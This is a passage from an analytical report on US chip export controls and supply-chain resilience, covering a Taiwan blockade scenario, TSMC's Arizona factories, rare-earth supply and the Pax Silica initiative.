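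The first objection to this calculation is that the existing stock of compute matters more than additions to it. Even in the worst row, the United States still has nearly four times as much compute as China a year after the shock, though its lead is much smaller than it would have been without a blockade. Its developers could also move chips from answering users' questions to training.

China's chip output might not survive either, because it depends on foreign machine parts and servicing, Japanese photoresist and scarce HBM. The United States could also press data centres abroad to stop renting chips to Chinese companies. A war would probably end most of these supplies. In a blockade short of war, other countries might hesitate to impose full sanctions, and China could keep importing while the United States went without Taiwanese chips. A limited blockade therefore threatens the American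 lead more than an open war would, although the war would do far more damage overall.

Beijing also had a potential reserve in the roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s held up in Hong Kong. Estimates from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Progress put these chips at between one and two and a half years of China's domestic output at the 2026 rate. If Beijing admitted them during a blockade, Chinese compute in the table would rise from 20 to between 26 and 32, and the US lead would fall below three to one.

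If Taiwan stopped making Nvidia's processors, an American ban on selling them to China would have little further effect, because China could hardly buy new ones anyway. American restrictions on chipmaking machines would matter more than before, because China would have far more capacity of its own if it had been able to buy EUV machines.

### Do the controls make a war more likely?

Chinese companies have long relied on TSMC, and many people in Taiwan believe this protects the island, because an attack would also cut off China's supply. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that US controls could weaken this protection. If they push China to make its own chips while the United States still depends on Taiwan, Chinese leaders might conclude that a war would hurt Americans more. The centre says this depends on timing, because it expects China to become self-sufficient if the most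 powerful AI takes a decade or more to arrive, but much less so if it arrives within two or three years.

Supporters of the controls can reply that they make an attack less attractive. Advanced processors help with weapons design, intelligence and cyberattacks, so China is a weaker opponent with less compute. Controls on chipmaking machines also reduce what China could gain by seizing TSMC's factories, which need constant supplies and servicing from the countries that would impose sanctions.

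China is also still far from self-sufficient in chips, since even its largest phone makers rely on TSMC. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would shrink China's economy by about 17% in the first year and the US economy by about 7%. The gap would narrow if China no longer needed Taiwanese chips, but lost trade would account for much of what remained.

The argument about dependence implies that the controls would reduce the danger in the next few years and increase it later, because a government that expects to need Taiwan's chips less each year has a reason to wait. But it is also plausible that a government that expects to fall further behind would act early, before the gap grows.

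The controls probably have some effect on China's dependence on TSMC. The clearest example is the November 2026 checks on chip factories, which make it harder for Chinese designers to order from TSMC. But Beijing was paying for domestic chip production long before 2022, and its claim to Taiwan is political and much older than the island's chip industry. Chips seem more likely to influence when and how China might act against Taiwan than whether it does, though there is no good evidence to measure even that.

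### Effect, costs and survival

The neon shortage, the 2024 earthquake and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did little to change the effect of the American controls. TSMC kept making Nvidia's processors, and the helium shortage reached China too, because the country still imports much of the helium it uses, according to *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026). China even stopped exporting helium for a time. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) lists this halt and the Qatari outage among the reasons Asian buyers turned to the United States.

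The chip rules added little to the cost of these shocks. Hospitals, laboratories and small manufacturers paid more for helium because of a war and because chipmakers could outbid them. In a blockade of Taiwan, the cost of any chip rule would be tiny compared with the loss of the chips themselves. American buyers would bear much of that loss, and so would buyers in countries outside the dispute.

No American chip rule appears to have changed because of the earthquake or the disruptions to neon and helium supplies. A blockade of Taiwan would put more pressure on the rules. Washington would have strong reason to keep its remaining processors at home, and the H200 rule already forbids sales to China that would delay an American order. But the United States would also need things from China, including older types of chips and the memory that Samsung and SK hynix make there. A threat to rare-earth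 supplies led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule in 2025. In a blockade, Beijing could withhold chips and memory as well as rare earths, and it would probably ask Washington to lift the controls on chipmaking machines in return for supplying them.

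## What governments do to reduce their exposure

In a crisis, a government that can get chips and minerals elsewhere has less reason to trade away its controls. Governments have tried to reach that position by subsidising factories at home, stockpiling materials, paying for new mines and refineries, and signing agreements with other producing countries. They also write delays and exceptions into the controls to protect particular companies.

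### TSMC's factories in Arizona

The US Congress committed $52.7 billion to the chip industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of this in grants, plus up to $5 billion in loans. In 2020 TSMC had announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix. It now plans to spend $265 billion on ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

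| Arizona factory | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fourth | Not given | Construction began in March 2026 | Not given |
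| Fifth | Not given | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | Not given |

Although TSMC already knew how to make the chips, it needed more than four years from announcing its Arizona plant to reach first volume production there. The plant is two generations behind TSMC's best lines in Taiwan. The dates come mainly from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

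Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. Neither figure measures the supply of AI processors. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the December ceremony that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in America were made there, and predicted that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%.

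AI processors made in Arizona also leave the factory unfinished. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so the chips must go to Taiwan, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in the United States. Amkor's plant should open in 2028 and TSMC's own in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. In the first half of 2028, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will start making the silicon slabs that sit under the processor and memory, but its contract does not cover attaching the chips to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

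If China blockaded Taiwan before 2028, TSMC could keep making wafers in Arizona but would struggle to turn them into AI processors. Intel already offers advanced packaging in the United States and could do some of the work, though processors designed for TSMC's packaging method would probably need changes first.

The factories don't protect American buyers from a worldwide shortage either. They add to supply, but American buyers still compete with everyone else for their output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked at the ceremony that he had no more wafers to share with his customers.

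TSMC told investors in 2025 that its overseas factories would reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later, according to a transcript on Stock Alarm. On its likely 2026 revenue of about $175 billion, a reduction of 2 to 4 points would be $3.5 billion to $7 billion a year. The whole American grant would cover that cost for one to two years. TSMC is expanding mainly because it expects strong demand from American customers, so a slump in AI spending could delay the later factories.

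Export controls can also work against the subsidies. Delays in granting licences for Solidigm's Chinese plant, for example, contributed to the company's decision to drop its New York complex.

### The European Chips Act

The EU adopted its Chips Act in 2023. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, say it aims to mobilise up to €43 billion to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Intel has since cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, and the American company Wolfspeed has cancelled one in Ensdorf. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act to make supply more secure.

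More wafer factories in Europe would not have prevented the Nexperia shortage, because the weak point, as in Arizona, was chip packaging.

Salkić and colleagues also used a language model to extract risks from the public documents of five companies in the chip supply chain, including Intel and Infineon. Trade restrictions were the main risk the companies shared. The model's ranking matched expert judgement only moderately (correlation 0.55), but the finding on trade restrictions fits the cases since 2022, and a subsidised factory does not protect its owner from a new licence rule.

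### Stockpiles

A stockpile supplies factories until they find another source. The amount needed is roughly the share of supply lost multiplied by the time it takes to replace that supply. If a Chinese ban removed 99% of a country's gallium and a new plant took three years to open, the country would need almost three years' worth. If a ban removed 36% of its antimony and other miners could fill the gap in a year, about four months' worth would be enough.

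The United States has long kept a National Defense Stockpile, but the law reserves it for national defence, so it would not have helped Honda during the chip shortage. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a separate reserve for civilian manufacturers, with a $10 billion loan from the US Export-Import Bank.

Stockpiles work best for materials that keep well and that many factories can use. Helium boils off, a processor made for one phone can't be used in another, and AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Filling a reserve during a shortage also raises prices for everyone else, as PC makers' early buying of DRAM has done.

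### New mines and refineries

China's control over minerals is strongest in processing. It mined about 70% of the world's rare earths in 2025 and refined 85%, according to Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*. The refining share, estimated by the International Energy Agency (IEA), fell from 90% in 2023 as new plants opened in the United States and Malaysia. The IEA's estimate is probably more reliable than Freedom Bunker's 91%.

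Mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took an average of more than 16 years to go from discovery to first production. Refineries can be quicker to build, but they may need hundreds of stages to separate the 17 rare earth metals, which are chemically very similar. Few companies outside China supply the equipment, and orders can take a long time to fill.

Most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so new supply depends on refinery owners being willing to install extra equipment. The United States last produced primary gallium in 1987, and plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Ukraine have stopped production since 2013. The American, Australian and Japanese governments are supporting an American company's plan to recover gallium at its alumina refinery in Western Australia. The company says the plant could supply up to 10% of the world's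 gallium. But the IEA estimates that AI data centres may need up to that much by 2030, so growth in demand could absorb the whole output.

Governments also have to persuade investors that prices will stay high enough for new plants to be profitable. A Chinese ban raises prices, but they may fall again once Beijing suspends it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. It also set a minimum price for the company's rare-earth oxide and guaranteed that all the magnets from a planned second factory would have buyers for ten years. These terms protect the company if China cuts its prices, but they shift the risk to taxpayers.

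### Can the United States catch up in ten months?

President Trump said in Manila on 17 November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, or by about mid-September 2027. McLaughlin (2026), in *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months*, also quotes him as saying, "Everything that we need we'll have in 10 months". Meeting American needs is a different goal from matching Chinese output. Fakti.bg's *Donald Trump* notes that he gave no volumes and did not say whether he was counting other countries' production.

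Mine output is the measure of rare earth production on which the United States could most easily catch up with China. American mines produced about 51,000 tonnes in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Says US Will Catch China On Rare Earth Mineral Production* (2026). China produced 70% of the world total, or more than 203,000 tonnes, since India's 2,900 tonnes were less than 1% of that total. The United States would have to at least quadruple its output to match China, which would take about 12 years at 12% annual growth, even if Chinese output did not grow.

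Magnets would be harder, because China makes nearly all of them. Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute, a think tank in Toronto, doubts that the United States could match China within a decade. He points out that the United States lacks processing plants and manufacturers as well as ore.

The second goal is more realistic but still unlikely by September 2027. The United States imported 53% of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used in 2024, down from more than 90% in 2021 to 2023, but the share rose to 67% in 2025. The US government might secure enough dysprosium and terbium for weapons by September 2027, since the military needs far less than carmakers do, but that would not protect chipmakers' suppliers from another Chinese licensing rule.

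### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration but is a "participating non-signatory", according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

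The *Pax Silica Declaration* binds its signatories to very little. It describes their cooperation with the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They support enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own rules. The declaration has no common control list, no promise to share supplies in a shortage and no penalty for leaving.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco, the text of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and resolved to set up working groups. Five proposed groups would cover subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security.

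The signatories included Singapore and Israel. BIS announced its rule on rented chips the same day, with new licence requirements for Singapore and factory checks that affected Israeli chip designers. Membership therefore did not protect either country from a policy shock from the group's own leader. It also did not protect Japan from China, which has effectively blocked exports of key minerals to Japan for nearly a year, after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan.

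The United States also offers members help with buying American AI products. However, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that foreign companies seem unable to join the consortia that sell AI technology packages under a related American export programme, which makes the programme less attractive to partners. The agreements place little burden on their members and could still prove useful if the working groups agree on shared stocks or common controls. So far, the 2023 Japanese and Dutch equipment rules, which came out of separate talks, have done more to restrict China.

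### Delays, exemptions and approved lists

BIS has used several ways to limit the disruption its rules cause.

| Technique | Example | What it softened | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition period | 29 days to comply with the 2024 HBM rule | Sellers could complete some orders | Chinese chipmakers stored HBM |
| Exemption for allied firms | Samsung and SK hynix plants in China, 2022 to 2025 | Memory output continued | Washington withdrew it |
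| Temporary licence | Annual licences for the same plants | Existing lines kept running | Solidigm could not plan its expansion |
| Approved designers | November 2026 checks on chip factories | Approved companies can keep ordering | Others reportedly faced paused deliveries at once |

A transition period helps the target as well as the seller. Suppose a Chinese factory normally buys ten machines a month and hears of a ban six months ahead. If it doubles its orders, it begins the ban with 60 spare machines, enough for another six months. The ban then starts to limit the factory a year after the announcement instead of at once. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip without notice, it avoided this problem but left the company with unsold stock. A grace period would have reduced that loss only by letting more of the chips go to China.

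The exemption for the Korean plants worked best because the companies had it from the start and did not need approval for each machine, but it also let them modernise factories in China. Annual licences give Washington more control, but a chip factory runs for decades and its owner can't plan new lines one year at a time.

Governments have had less success when they seek exemptions after a rule appears. The Dutch government did not secure one for Nexperia before its dispute with China cut off supplies. Lists of approved designers have the same timing problem. A list can prevent disruption if BIS approves the main harmless customers before the rule starts, but in November 2026 manufacturers had only days to work out who qualified.

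### Does self-sufficiency weaken the controls?

Each of these programmes creates another supplier somewhere, which weakens export controls because they depend on there being few suppliers. China's programme is the clearest case, since its toolmakers are taking sales from foreign ones. The United States and its allies are trying to weaken China's control over minerals in the same way. Clayton and colleagues' estimates imply that the first new supplier weakens a chokepoint the most.

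Subsidies can also weaken controls by adding too much capacity. If AI demand slowed around 2028, just as the new memory plants opened, the resulting glut would give exporters more reason to lobby for sales to China.

Defenders of the controls reply that the hardest stages take a decade or more to copy. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV research into machines that chipmakers could use in volume production. TSMC took years to reproduce in Arizona a process it had already mastered, which supports the argument. China's position in minerals is also proving durable. Its share of rare-earth refining fell by 5 percentage points in two years, and at that rate it would not reach 50% until about 2039. Western governments have spent more since those two years, so the decline could speed up.

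The reply is weaker for more standard technology, such as Nexperia's simple chips and CXMT's ordinary memory. A decade may be too long an estimate even for EUV, because China did not start from nothing in 2022. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

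Unlike the Chinese programme, the American one moves part of the chokepoint to the United States without creating a competitor, because TSMC, which owns the new Arizona factories, already dominates advanced chipmaking. The US government gains direct legal authority over those factories and depends less on the foreign direct product rule. Taiwan loses some of its leverage, and China still has no new supplier.
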